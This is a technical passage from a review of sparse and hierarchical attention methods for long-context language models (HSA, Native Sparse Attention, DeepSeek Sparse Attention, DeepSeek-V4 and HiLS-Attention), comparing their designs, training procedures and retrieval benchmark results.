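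Each component's effect depends on the others. Without the bypassing path, the summary token improved the average at 4K but lowered it slightly at 32M. With a single encoder layer, adding only the summary token or only the bypassing path lowered the 32M average by more than 15 points, but adding both raised it from 54 to 75. Judging from the scores, some of the longest tests probably used fewer than 100 prompts per task, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

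RAMba's average at 8 million tokens rose from 18 to 75 with the same three components and an added network for the bypassing path.

Other kinds of attention failed much earlier:

| Model | Training length | 4K | 32K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSA with all components | 4,096 | 87.9 | 84.9 | 85.7 |
| Full attention with YaRN | 4,096 | 85.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mamba-2 | 4,096 | 65.4 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Landmark Attention | 756 | 53.3 | 39.3 | 0 |
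| Stick-breaking attention over all tokens | 1,024 | 45.4 | 43.3 | 27.3 |

Leng and colleagues trained Landmark Attention on shorter sequences so that it would need the same amount of computation as HSA. Landmark Attention's score at 4K therefore already tests length generalisation. HSA still did better relative to training length, scoring 86 at about 250 times its training length, while Landmark Attention scored zero at about 170 times its own.

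Their model using Native Sparse Attention (NSA), a DeepSeek design that the next section describes, found only 23% of single needles at 4K. This result is harder to interpret, because *Every Token Counts* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured 97% at the same length with a slightly larger NSA model. Details of the training set-up evidently matter a lot in these comparisons.

On BABILong, the full HSA model kept high accuracy up to eight million tokens, while the sliding-window model stayed near random guessing, about 30%. Leng and colleagues had fine-tuned the models on BABILong's puzzles too.

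### Candidates, chunks and fresh retrieval

Leng and colleagues then varied the training length, the number of chunks retrieved ($k$), and how often the model makes a new selection.

| Model | 4K | 128K | 1M | 8M | 32M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K training, $k = 8$, new selection at every token | 87.9 | 85.7 | 85.8 | 82.2 | 79.8 |
| 1K training | 17.6 | 12.1 | | | |
| 2K training | 73.3 | 56.6 | | | |
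| 8K training | 95.3 | 93.9 | 89.5 | 79.2 | 61.7 |
| $k = 64$ | 93.9 | 92.7 | 88.5 | 74.1 | 69.7 |
| New selection every 8 tokens | 71.8 | 54.6 | | | |

A text of 1,024 tokens has only 16 chunks, so a model that retrieves eight of them learns little about telling good chunks from bad ones. At 4,096 tokens, the model chooses from up to 64 chunks, and its recall begins to carry over to much longer texts.

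More candidates aren't always better, though. The model trained at 8K beat the one trained at 4K up to one million tokens but fell behind at eight million, and was 18 points worse at 32 million. At that length it still found 95% of single needles but scored only 45% on each of the other two tasks. Leng and colleagues describe a clear positive link between training length and extrapolation, but their results support this only up to one million tokens.

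With $k = 64$, a model can read every chunk of a 4K training text, so it never has to leave any out. This gave better results than a smaller $k$ up to one million tokens and worse results beyond. Leng and colleagues conclude that a model must be trained with strict selection to generalise to extreme lengths.

But at 32 million tokens, stricter selection helped noticeably only on single needles, the easiest task, where accuracy was 82% with $k = 8$ and 51% with $k = 64$. On the two harder tasks, the scores were within a point of each other.

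The case for a fresh selection at every token is clearer. When the model kept its selection for eight tokens, accuracy at 4K rose slightly on single needles, from 92% to 94%, but fell from 79% to 32% on the test with two questions. At 128K, accuracy on the two-question test was 6%. The model can find a single needle with one successful search, but to give a two-part answer it has to look in a new place partway through. GCA, which keeps its selection for a whole chunk, would presumably have the same problem.

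### Finding the right chunk and using it

A wrong answer can mean that the model never retrieved the right chunk, or retrieved it but failed to use it. Leng and colleagues distinguished these failures by recording which chunks each model selected in the needle tests. At eight million tokens, every version except the one with neither encoder nor bypassing path had the right chunk among the eight it selected.

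The models differed more in how highly they ranked the right chunk. When it came first, they usually answered correctly, but accuracy dropped sharply as its rank fell. This is because HSA also uses the retrieval score to set how much each chunk contributes. In the stick-breaking example, the last chunk gets 3% of the weight, so a fact in it could easily have too little influence on the answer. The encoder and summary token helped rank the right chunk higher. The bypassing path also raised accuracy when the model had already retrieved that chunk.

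In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, Hu and colleagues measured this in HiLS-Attention, a later design that also weights chunks by their retrieval scores. They compared a version with no position encoding to one with HoPE on the multi-key needle test at 32K tokens, four times the training length.

| At 32K tokens | No position encoding | HoPE |
|---|---|---|
| Right chunk among the top eight in at least one layer | 97.5% | 99.5% |
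| Right chunk ranked first in at least one layer | 39.0% | 96.5% |
| Correct answers | 16% | 89% |

Both versions almost always retrieved the chunk, but only the version that also ranked it first could answer reliably. Checking only whether the chunk was in the top eight would not have revealed this problem.

These figures also show that removing position encoding does not guarantee that retrieval will generalise, which qualifies an argument in the HSA papers. *Every Token Counts* lists three essentials for length generalisation: no position encoding in retrieved text, separate attention for each chunk, and weighting by retrieval scores. In HiLS, leaving out position encoding made ranking worse on long texts. The two designs differ, though, because HSA models such as the one in *Every Token Counts* keep RoPE in their sliding windows, while the HiLS version had no position encoding anywhere.

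### The role of fine-tuning

After pre-training, Leng and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the same three RULER tasks they later tested, using about an eighth as many tokens as in pre-training. The background text in those tasks came from the pre-training data. They call their results "training-free length extrapolation", but the results are training-free only in that the models weren't trained at the longer test lengths.

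This shows that a model can learn a search on texts of 4K tokens and repeat it on texts of 32 million. Whether training on ordinary text teaches the model to search, or whether the skill carries over to questions in another form, remains untested here. RAMba's very different limits on passkeys and single needles suggest that the skill may not carry over.

The tests also get longer without getting much more confusing. The test that asks for two of six needles still has only six at 32 million tokens, and the rest of the added length is ordinary text. After fine-tuning, a model may only need to recognise the format of a needle to discard nearly all of that text. A real archive of that size could contain thousands of passages that resemble the answer, and such passages did the most harm in Liu's experiments. The GCA, HSA and HiLS papers also share an author, Xiang Hu, so they are not fully independent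 tests of the idea.

### HSA-UltraLong

In *Every Token Counts* (November 2025), Hu and colleagues scale HSA up to two models called HSA-UltraLong. One has 0.5 billion parameters and was trained on four trillion tokens. The other has eight billion parameters, uses one billion of them for each token, and was trained on eight trillion tokens. Both models replace the stick-breaking weights with a softmax.

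A 512-token window tends to hurt performance on ordinary tasks, so Hu and colleagues used one of 4,096 tokens. But models trained from scratch with the larger window failed to retrieve anything beyond 4K tokens. The team thinks the window already handled most of what the training text required, so HSA had little to learn. Cabannes and colleagues gave the same explanation for why xLSTM layers recall poorly when combined with long windows.

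The solution is a warm-up stage in which the model uses a 512-token window and reads all the chunks of a 16K-token text through HSA. RULER tasks appear in 1% of the training samples. Once the model can find needles far outside the window, training continues with the larger window and a smaller $k$. A later stage uses documents of up to 32K tokens and again sets $k$ high enough to cover the whole text. The large models therefore train for two stages without real selection, which suggests that strict selection throughout training isn't necessary.

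In a trial with models of about 0.5 billion parameters, a model given this warm-up and trained on 16K-token texts scored 90% on a harder needle test at 64K tokens and 66% at one million. A full-attention model scored 5% and 0%. A different warm-up, in which the model had to copy its input, led to 93% accuracy at both lengths but higher perplexity.

After the 32K stage, the eight-billion-parameter model found single needles almost perfectly in texts of up to 16 million tokens. Before that stage, its accuracy fell as texts got longer, even though it had already trained on 16K-token texts. Most documents in an ordinary collection rarely require the model to look back that far, so training on long texts can give it less practice at long-range retrieval than their length suggests. Model size made little difference to plain retrieval, but the larger model was better at variable tracking.

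On 14 standard benchmarks, the larger model averaged 57.3, compared with 56.6 for a full-attention model with the same training data. The two also differed in training length and in how they divided their parameters among specialised subnetworks, so the small lead doesn't prove that HSA improves ordinary performance. Many of these benchmarks use prompts that fit within the 4K window, so the results mainly show that adding HSA didn't make the model worse on these tasks.

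Fine-tuning on short conversations could weaken recall at long distances again, probably because the large window was enough to handle those conversations. On short texts, HSA was also no faster than an optimised version of full attention.

A later small-scale comparison was less favourable to HSA-UltraLong. In *Hierarchical Sparse Attention Done Right*, Hu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained several designs with 345 million parameters on 8K-token texts. One was HSA-UltraLong with a 512-token window and 32 retrieved chunks. At 8K, HSA-UltraLong found 87% of single needles and scored 23% on variable tracking, while full attention scored 100% and 34%. At 16K, full attention with RoPE had dropped to zero on both. HSA-UltraLong still found 65% of single needles at 512K, but scored only 8% on variable tracking.

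## Native Sparse Attention and DeepSeek Sparse Attention: selection in large models

The largest HSA model has eight billion parameters. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has used selection by relevance in models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters and has trained the selection in two ways. Native Sparse Attention (NSA) learns to select during pre-training, together with the rest of the model. DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) adds a small selector to a finished model and trains it to imitate full attention.

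### Three branches

*Native Sparse Attention* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives each attention layer three branches. The compressed branch covers the whole past at low resolution. A small trained network turns every run of 32 keys into one compressed key and does the same for the values. A new run starts every 16 tokens, so neighbouring runs overlap by half. The selected branch reads the original keys and values of 16 chunks of 64 tokens each. These always include the first chunk of the text and the two most recent ones, and the other 13 depend on the query. The third branch is a sliding window of 512 tokens.

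The compressed branch also decides which chunks the selected branch reads. Five compressed runs overlap each 64-token chunk, three of them entirely and the outer two by half. If the query gives them the attention weights $c_1, \dots, c_5$, the chunk's score is

$$p = c_1 + 2c_2 + 2c_3 + 2c_4 + c_5$$

This takes almost no extra work, because the layer needs the weights for the compressed branch anyway. The layer then adds up the outputs of the three branches:

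$$o = g_{\text{cmp}}\, o_{\text{cmp}} + g_{\text{sel}}\, o_{\text{sel}} + g_{\text{win}}\, o_{\text{win}}$$

A small network computes the three gates from the current token's vector, and each gate lies between 0 and 1. The gate on the selected chunks can therefore be close to 0 for a token where distant context isn't useful, which the fixed gate in Memorizing Transformers did not allow. Each branch also has its own keys and values. Yuan and colleagues separate them because a model learns local patterns faster, which could otherwise interfere with learning distant ones. Cabannes and colleagues saw a similar effect with long windows.

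The next-token loss trains NSA's compressed keys because the output of the compression branch feeds into the prediction. No gradient passes through the top-k selection, so the keys are trained to bring in useful compressed values, which is not quite the same as identifying chunks worth reading in full. This may be one reason some small-scale re-tests found weak recall with NSA.

### Why heads share a selection

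The model in the paper has 64 query heads per layer in four groups of 16, and the heads in a group share their keys and values. To generate a token, the graphics card has to load every chunk that any head in the group selects. If the 16 heads each chose 13 chunks independently, the card could have to load 211 different chunks for the group, or about 13,500 tokens. NSA adds up the 16 heads' chunk scores and selects the same chunks for all of them, so the card loads only 1,024 tokens for the group.

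The drawback is that the other heads can outweigh a single one. Suppose one head puts all of its attention on a chunk that no other head attends to, and the other 15 heads spread theirs evenly over 13 other chunks. Ignoring the doubling in the formula, the lone head's chunk scores 1 and the others score 1.15 each, so the lone head's chunk is not selected. This is a worst case, since attention usually spreads over far more chunks.

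### Results against full attention

Yuan and colleagues trained two models, one with NSA and the other with full attention. Each has 27 billion parameters, of which three billion are active for each token. They trained both on about 270 billion tokens in texts of 8K tokens, then on texts of 32K tokens with YaRN. In a needle-in-a-haystack test with texts of up to 64K tokens, twice the longest training length, the NSA model found the needle at every position.

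The next table shows results on LongBench, a collection of tasks on long documents. In the last two rows, the full-attention model uses a selection method it never trained with, limited to 2,560 tokens per query.

| Method | Average | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | Passage retrieval (English) | Government reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 43.7 | 35.0 | 30.5 | 83.0 | 32.4 |
| NSA | 46.9 | 43.7 | 35.6 | 90.5 | 30.7 |
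| Exact top-k | 42.3 | 32.1 | 28.8 | 81.0 | 31.6 |
| Quest | 39.2 | 29.5 | 24.5 | 79.2 | 29.3 |

NSA improved most over full attention on questions that combine facts from several documents, and scored slightly lower on summarising reports. Applying exact top-k selection to the full-attention model lowered its average by 1.4 points, while NSA, which was trained with selection, beat full attention by 3.2. Part of that lead may have little to do with distant text, because NSA also averaged higher on nine general tests, most with short prompts (45.6 against 44.3).

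In a smaller trial with three billion parameters, Yuan and colleagues compared NSA's way of choosing chunks with Quest's bound and with a separate scorer trained to predict how much attention each chunk would get. Both alternatives led to a higher training loss than NSA. Seven months later, DeepSeek nevertheless adopted a closely related trained scorer, but used it to choose single tokens in a model that had already learned full attention.

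NSA also reads far less data than full attention. With 64K tokens of context, it loads 5,632 keys and values to generate each token, instead of 65,536. About 4,100 of the 5,632 belong to the compressed branch, and that number grows with the length of the text.

### A small indexer scores every token

DeepSeek (2025) released V3.2-Exp, the first model with DSA, on September 29, 2025. It started from V3.1-Terminus, a full-attention model with a context of 128K tokens. DSA has no compressed branch, no chunks and no separate window. Each layer gets a lightning indexer, which is a much cheaper version of attention with few heads and numbers stored in eight bits. As *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes it, the indexer scores past token $s$ for the current token $t$ as

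$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j} w_{t,j} \, \max(0,\; q_{t,j} \cdot k_s)$$

Each indexer head $j$ has its own query $q_{t,j}$ and weight $w_{t,j}$, both computed from the current token. All the heads compare their queries with the same small key $k_s$. The main attention then computes its own softmax over the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, with no places reserved for recent tokens.

DeepSeek replaces negative products with zero because this is fast to compute, but it also changes which tokens the model selects. In this invented example, the two heads have weights 1 and 0.5.

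| Past token | Match in head 1 | Match in head 2 | Plain weighted sum | Indexer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −6 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Token A matches one head very well and the other very badly. In a plain sum, the bad match would cancel most of the good one and A would score below B, but the zero floor prevents this and keeps A ahead. This suits an indexer that selects tokens for many attention heads at once, since a token that matters to one head is often irrelevant to the rest.

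DSA can also select 2,048 tokens from 2,048 different places, and it avoids averaging over chunks, which can obscure a single relevant key. However, its indexer has to score every past token.

### Learning to imitate full attention

DeepSeek trained the indexer in two stages. During the dense warm-up, the model kept full attention and all its weights stayed frozen except those of the indexer. For each token, the researchers added up the attention weights from all heads and scaled the result to sum to one. This gives a target distribution $p_t$ over the past. The indexer's softmax, $\hat{p}_t$, should match it, and the loss measures the difference:

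$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \sum_s p_{t,s} \log \frac{p_{t,s}}{\hat{p}_{t,s}}$$

This stage took 1,000 steps and 2.1 billion tokens.

A budget of 2,048 tokens leaves room for a token that receives strong attention from only one head, even though the target adds up attention across all heads. In a model with 128 heads, a token that gets 6.25% of one head's attention has at least 1/2,048 of the combined total. At most 2,048 tokens can have a share that large, so an indexer that matched the target perfectly would select all of them. A real indexer misses some, as the 60% overlap mentioned earlier shows, but most of the tokens it misses probably carry little weight.

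In the sparse training stage, DeepSeek trained all the weights for 15,000 steps on 944 billion tokens, with the model attending only to the selected tokens. DeepSeek still trained the indexer to match the main attention, but only over the tokens the indexer had selected. A token that the indexer wrongly left out no longer appeared in its loss, so the indexer depended heavily on what it had learned in the warm-up.

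The indexer learns only from the attention weights, while the next-token loss trains the rest of the model. In GCA and HSA, by contrast, the next-token loss trains retrieval by raising the scores of chunks that improve the prediction. Learning by imitation gives the indexer a detailed target for every token from the first step, but it can only learn to find tokens the model already attends to.

A warm-up can also help when the model is trained from scratch. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* found that attention patterns change quickly in the first few hundred steps of training. An untrained indexer selects uninformative tokens during that period, so both the model and the indexer learn more slowly. Starting with a short phase of full attention improved long-context retrieval.

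### Recall after the switch

DeepSeek found that V3.2-Exp did not perform substantially worse than V3.1-Terminus on short or long texts. In independent tests, V3.2-Exp scored four points higher in reasoning mode on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, and did better on several measures of Fiction.liveBench. V3.2-Exp had also trained on another 944 billion tokens, so these gains don't show that selection improves recall, but they do make a large loss unlikely. DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half with the release.

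Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University give more detailed recall figures in *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report for a 744-billion-parameter model. They added DSA to a full-attention model using a similar warm-up and only 20 billion tokens of sparse training. The table compares the base models at 128K tokens.

| Attention | Needles, several questions | Needles, several values | SQuAD | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
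| Full | 100.0 | 95.5 | 79.7 | 66.3 |
| DSA | 100.0 | 97.0 | 86.0 | 63.0 |

The results are about even, with a gain on questions about one passage and a small loss on questions that combine two.

They also tested a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, after each of the two training stages. With full attention, it scored 79.2 on RULER at 128K tokens. After the warm-up alone, before the model had adapted to selection, it scored 71.4. Another 150 billion tokens of joint training raised the score to 78.9. At 32K, the three scores were 93.0, 90.1 and 93.5. The indexer thus learns to find most of what the model needs from imitation alone, and the model learns to work with the selected tokens during joint training.

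*GLM-5* calls DSA "lossless by construction" because the cache keeps every token, but this is true only of storage. Each token still attends to just 2,048 others, and the 7.9 points lost after the warm-up show that this limit can hurt performance.

### Windows compared with selected tokens

The same report tests sliding windows on GLM-9B, a 40-layer model with full attention. The researchers replaced full attention with a 4,096-token window in half of the layers and trained the model for another 190 billion tokens. One version alternated window layers and full layers, while the other used a search at 16K tokens to choose which layers kept full attention. MRCR is a test with several similar needles, and RepoQA tests retrieval of code from a large repository.

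| GLM-9B | RULER, 64K | RULER, 128K | MRCR, 128K | RepoQA, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | 85.4 | 75.3 | 35.4 | 65.8 |
| Windows in alternate layers | 65.9 | 44.9 | 28.8 | 39.3 |
| Windows in layers chosen by search | 83.7 | 69.6 | 33.6 | 51.2 |

Alternating windows lost 30 points on RULER at 128K, even though half of the layers still had full attention. Carefully choosing which layers kept full attention recovered most of that loss, presumably because retrieval depends on a few heads in particular layers. The 64K column gives a fairer comparison, since the window models were trained at a context length of 64K tokens and the original at 128K.

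DSA lost 0.4 points at 128K while restricting every layer. This strongly favours selection, but it isn't a controlled comparison, because the window and DSA results come from different base models with different amounts of training.

Windows in every layer do far worse. *INTRA* (2026) gave all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B a window and adapted the model to it. Widening the window from 575 to 4,096 tokens raised the needle score at 4K tokens from 11% to 100%. At 32K, the same change raised the score only from 0% to 11%, close to the share of the text that the window covers.

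*Latent Sparse Attention* (Kubicek, Caciolai and colleagues, 2026) compared windows and selection under equal conditions, though in a model of only 0.5 billion parameters. One layer in four used attention, and the others used a form of linear attention. All versions trained on the same data, first at 4K tokens and then at 128K. Each sparse version read about 2,560 tokens per query, and the window version read only the most recent ones. The paper's own method, N-LSA, groups similar keys into clusters and reads the tokens of the clusters that match best. The table shows RULER scores.

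| Attention | 4K | 16K | 64K | 128K | Validation loss at 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 53.9 | 42.5 | 35.6 | 34.7 | 1.085 |
| N-LSA | 52.2 | 41.5 | 32.9 | 32.2 | 1.085 |
| NSA | 39.4 | 31.6 | 18.9 | 19.2 | 1.117 |
| Sliding window | 26.7 | 10.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.154 |

When all read the same number of tokens, N-LSA kept over 90% of full attention's score at 128K, while the window kept less than 10%. NSA kept only 55%, so the method of selection also mattered a great deal. Yet the window's perplexity was only 7% higher than full attention's, and it did as well as the others on commonsense tests with short texts.

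### Compressed entries in DeepSeek-V4

DSA reads fewer tokens but still keeps all of them in the cache. DeepSeek also reduced the cache in DeepSeek-V4, which it previewed on April 24, 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two kinds of attention that alternate through the layers.

Compressed sparse attention (CSA) merges every four tokens into one entry, then uses an indexer to select entries, as DSA does. Each entry is a weighted average over eight tokens, its own four and the four before them. The model learns the weights separately for each of the entry's 512 numbers. One number can therefore come almost entirely from the first token and another from the third, so the entry can keep details that a plain average would blur. The smaller model, V4-Flash, selects 512 entries per query, which stand for 2,048 tokens. The larger V4-Pro selects 1,024, which stand for 4,096 tokens.

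Heavily compressed attention (HCA) merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries, or 8,192 of them for a text of 1,048,576 tokens. This gives every query a rough view of the whole text without any selection, much like the compressed branch in NSA. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), 21 of the 43 layers in V4-Flash select entries and 20 read the heavily compressed ones. The first two layers use only a sliding window.

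All the other layers also have a window, covering just 128 tokens. They need one because a token can't read an entry until the whole run is complete. Otherwise the entry would contain information from later tokens. With runs of 128 tokens, up to 127 of the most recent tokens would be unreadable without the window, which keeps them uncompressed. Older text exists only in compressed form, so recalling a number exactly depends on how well the merging preserves its digits.

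Each attention head in V4 has a learned number that adds a term to the softmax denominator, so the weights on real tokens can sum to much less than one. A head can therefore put almost no weight on the tokens it has retrieved, and V4 doesn't need a token to serve as an attention sink either.

DeepSeek trained V4-Flash with full attention for the first trillion tokens. It lengthened the training texts from 4K to 16K, 64K and then one million tokens, and introduced selection at 64K after a short warm-up of the indexer. It trained V4-Pro with full attention for longer. Both models were trained on texts of up to one million tokens, so their recall at that length is not length generalisation, unlike HSA's.

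On LongBench v2, the base model of V3.2 scored 40.2, V4-Flash 44.7 and V4-Pro 51.5. V4-Flash has about a third as many active parameters as V3.2. But the training data also changed, so the gain can't be attributed to the attention design. At one million tokens, V4-Flash's cache is 7% the size of V3.2's.

### One search for many layers

V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek released on September 10, 2026, drops the heavily compressed layers and lets layers share their work. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the layers that read the distant past work in one of three modes:

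| Mode | Stored entries | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Computes its own | Makes its own from all entries |
| Reindex | Shares those of an earlier layer | Makes its own |
| Reuse | Shares those of an earlier layer | Copies that of an earlier layer |

Every layer still computes its own attention queries, so two layers that read the same entries can take different information from them. Each layer also keeps its own sliding window.

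In the upper half of the 40 layers, a hierarchical indexer narrows the search further. The first layer in full mode scores every entry and selects 512 for itself. It also divides the entries into blocks of eight, gives each block the score of its best entry, and keeps the highest-scoring blocks. The later layers in reindex mode choose their own 512 entries only from these blocks. Keeping 2,048 blocks, for example, gives them a pool of 16,384 entries. If an entry holds four tokens, as in V4, this pool covers a sixteenth of a million-token text.

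The later layers therefore can't find anything that the first one left out of the pool. This could hurt tasks that need several searches in sequence, such as variable tracking. The harm should be limited, because the pool is 32 times as large as each selection and the layers in the lower half have already searched the text without this restriction. DeepSeek also applied the pool during the later stages of training, so the model could adapt to it.

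DeepSeek trained this model with selection from the beginning at 64K tokens, without a dense warm-up. The warm-ups in V3.2 and V4 are therefore useful but not essential, at least at this scale. According to DeepSeek, the base model is about as good as V4-Pro's base model at knowledge, reasoning and code, with a third of the parameters.

The shared entries and four-bit storage reduce the cache for distant text to 890 bytes per token. That is 0.87 GiB for 1,048,576 tokens, compared with 128 GiB for the ordinary 32-layer model from the first section. Lengthening the context from 4K to one million tokens increases the computation for each generated token by only a quarter.

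When a user returns to a stored conversation, the system has to rebuild the window caches. Doing this exactly would require processing one window of tokens for every layer, but DeepSeek processes only one window in total and found a negligible loss. This fits Xiao's argument that the effective reach of stacked windows is about one window, although here the selected entries can also supply what the windows lose.

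### Searching less of the past

An indexer that scores every past token still takes time quadratic in the length of the text. For 1,048,576 tokens, each indexer head makes about 550 billion comparisons in each layer, while attention to 2,048 tokens takes about two billion per head. Each indexer comparison takes much less compute, but the indexer makes 256 times as many. *IndexCache* (2026) points out that every layer repeats this work, and avoids some of it by reusing selections across layers. Kubicek and colleagues found that in a layer of GLM-5.3-Flash, a recent model that merges four keys into one before scoring, the indexer took 98% of the time needed to process a prompt of ten million tokens.

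The solution is again to score summaries first. But a summary of consecutive tokens averages keys that may have little in common, so several methods from late 2026 group keys by similarity instead of position.

*LongCat Recall Sparse Attention* (Zhang, Xiao and Zhang, 2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, divides the text into sections of 1,024 tokens. Within each section, it sorts the keys into groups of eight that point in similar directions, and stores eight groups together as a page. It scores each group by comparing the query with the group's average key, and gives each page the score of its best group, so a page can score highly even if only one of its groups is relevant. The original indexer then scores every key in the best pages, together with the first 64 tokens, the last 512 and any that aren't yet in a group, and selects the highest-scoring tokens from all of these. Scoring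 groups instead of single keys reduces the number of scores in the first step to an eighth. At one million tokens, selection runs 4.7 times as fast as in DSA.

A page with an important key may never reach the second step. *AttentionIndex* measures how often a similar two-step search recovers the tokens that the full indexer would choose. On documents from LongBench v2, with 24K candidates in the second step, the search recovered 89.7% of these tokens for GLM-5.3 and 90.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Searching with summaries of consecutive keys recovered 67.2% and 75.9%, respectively.

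Latent Sparse Attention adds this kind of search to existing models. Kubicek and colleagues freeze the model and train two small added matrices per layer, which project keys and queries to 64 numbers each. As in DSA, the training target is the model's own attention. They cluster the projected keys into buckets of about eight, and each query attends to up to 4,096 tokens from the best-matching buckets, plus the first four tokens and the latest 512.

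They tested this on RULER at lengths of up to ten million tokens. With the clusters, Qwen-3.8-27B stayed within five points of its full-attention score up to one million tokens. At ten million, it scored 63.9 with the clusters and 59.9 with full attention. On PaperTrail, which tests whether a model can connect invented facts hidden in real scientific papers, it scored 29.1 with the clusters and 19.8 with full attention at the same length. Full attention needed a 40-fold YaRN extension at ten million tokens, so its lower scores may reflect dilution and unfamiliar positions.

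GLM-5.3-Flash, which already selects tokens with a trained indexer, stayed within three points of its original score up to one million tokens. It scored up to eight points lower than the original between two and five million tokens, and was within four points of it at ten million. Above one million tokens, each RULER task had only 20 prompts, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. At ten million tokens, the time to the first output token fell from about 450 seconds to 200 on eight graphics cards.

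This version still compares each query with every bucket, so its computation grows quadratically with text length, though with a smaller constant. To reduce the comparisons, Kubicek and colleagues also arranged the buckets in a tree. A query starts with a few large clusters and opens only the best ones at each level, so the number of comparisons per query grows with the logarithm of the text length. On Qwen, the tree was about as accurate as the flat search. On GLM-5.3-Flash at ten million tokens, it lowered the RULER score from 66.8 to 55.8. The loss may occur because skipping a cluster near the top of the tree excludes everything below it. Kubicek and colleagues leave open whether training the whole model with the tree would fix this.

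## HiLS-Attention: scoring chunks by the attention they would receive

HiLS-Attention (Hierarchical Landmark Sparse Attention) keeps chunks of consecutive tokens rather than grouping keys by similarity, and improves the summaries by learning to predict how much attention each whole chunk would receive. Hu, Wei and colleagues describe it in *Hierarchical Sparse Attention Done Right*, a Tencent paper of July 2026. The next-token loss trains the selection, as in GCA and HSA, but HiLS adds only 0.6% to a small model's parameters, compared with 12.7% for HSA-UltraLong. It can also replace full attention in a model that has already been trained.

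### What an average misses

Under full attention, the weight that a query gives to a chunk $c$ is proportional to the sum of the exponentiated scores of its tokens:

$$Z_c = \sum_{j \in c} e^{s_j}$$

Dividing $Z_c$ by the same sum over the whole text gives the chunk's share of the attention. The divisor is the same for every chunk, so $Z_c$ alone is enough to rank them. In this section, "attention mass" means $Z_c$. Tian, Ghai and colleagues (2026) show in *COBS* that, under some simplifying assumptions, keeping the chunks with the largest mass minimises a bound on the error from leaving out the rest.

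Computing the exact mass means reading every key, so a fast selector has to estimate the mass from a summary. The following invented example uses chunks of four tokens and the query $q = (2, 0)$, and leaves out the division by $\sqrt{d}$.

| Chunk | Keys | Scores | Score of the average key | Attention mass | Logarithm of the mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0), (0, 4), (0, 0), (0, 0) | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 2,984 | 8.00 |
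| B | four times (1.5, 0) | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 80 | 4.39 |

Chunk A would receive 37 times as much attention as B, but a selector that uses average keys ranks B first. An average works well when all the scores in a chunk are similar, because the logarithm of the mass is then close to the average score plus the logarithm of the number of tokens. For B, the two are exactly equal. When one score dominates, as in a needle test, the logarithm of the mass is close to the highest score instead. Larger chunks make the problem worse, since a score of 8 among 63 zeros averages 0.125. *Uncertainty-gated selection for block-sparse attention* (2026) describes the same failure.

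### A summary key and an entropy term

Each HiLS chunk holds 63 ordinary tokens and a landmark token. Landmark Attention used the landmark's key as the summary. HiLS uses the landmark's query, $q_c$, to attend to the chunk's own tokens, and takes the weighted average of their keys:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{q_c \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{m \in c} e^{q_c \cdot k_m}}, \qquad k'_c = \sum_{j \in c} p_j k_j$$

This choice comes from treating the logarithm of the mass as a function of the query, $f(q) = \ln \sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j}$. The slope of $f$ at $q_c$ is exactly $k'_c$, so a straight-line approximation around $q_c$ is

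$$f(q) \approx f(q_c) + k'_c \cdot (q - q_c)$$

By the definition of $p_j$, $\ln p_j = q_c \cdot k_j - f(q_c)$. Averaging both sides with the weights $p_j$ gives $f(q_c) = q_c \cdot k'_c + H_c$, where $H_c = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$ is the entropy of the weights. The terms with $q_c$ then cancel, which leaves

$$f(q) \approx q \cdot k'_c + H_c$$

The model therefore needs only one vector and one number to score a chunk. The entropy is zero when the landmark's query puts all its weight on one token and highest when it spreads the weight evenly. The entropy corrects for many tokens with the same score having a larger total mass than a single token with that score.

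Suppose the landmark query of chunk A is $(1, 0)$. This query puts 95% of its weight on the first token, so the summary key is $(3.79, 0.07)$ and the entropy is 0.26. For the query $(2, 0)$, the estimate is 7.85, close to the true 8.00. The estimate for B is exact, so HiLS ranks the two chunks correctly. A landmark query of zero would weight all tokens equally, so the formula would reduce to the plain average plus a constant.

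The approximation is good only for queries similar to the landmark's. The query $(0, 2)$ matches the second token of A just as strongly, but the estimate is 0.40 instead of 8.00. With a landmark query of $(1, 1)$, both queries would get an estimate of 4.71, which is far too low but still puts A ahead of B. A chunk with several unrelated facts is therefore harder to summarise than a chunk with one. The formula can underestimate a chunk's mass but never overestimate it, because $f$ curves upwards and the straight line can't rise above it. Any error in Quest's bound is instead an overestimate.

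Tian and colleagues argue that every summary of this kind, which multiplies a vector by the query and adds a constant, leaves out how widely the scores in a chunk spread. They did not test HiLS, but its formula has that form. Their method adds half the variance of the scores to the average score. In the example, this gives chunk A an estimate of 9.39 for both queries, which is too high but enough to find either fact. In models of 1.2 billion parameters, the added term raised the RULER score at 32K tokens from 55.5 to 82.0. Storing more detail about the spread eventually made results worse, apparently because chunks full of distractors also have widely spread keys. Their formula expands around a query of zero, whereas HiLS can learn to place the landmark query near the queries that matter.

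### Training the estimate

The layer reads the 32 chunks with the highest estimates $\hat{s}_c$. It runs a separate softmax inside each one to get an output $o_c$, then combines these outputs with the tokens of a small sliding window in a second softmax:

$$o = \frac{\sum_{c} e^{\hat{s}_c}\, o_c + \sum_{j \in \text{window}} e^{s_j} v_j}{\sum_{c} e^{\hat{s}_c} + \sum_{j \in \text{window}} e^{s_j}}$$

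If the estimates were exact, this would equal an ordinary softmax over all the tokens the layer reads. Suppose the layer reads both chunks from the example, and the window has a mass of 500. The strongly matching token would get 84% of the weight with exact masses and 81% with the HiLS estimate. With the estimate from the average key, it would get only 5%, even though the layer selected its chunk.

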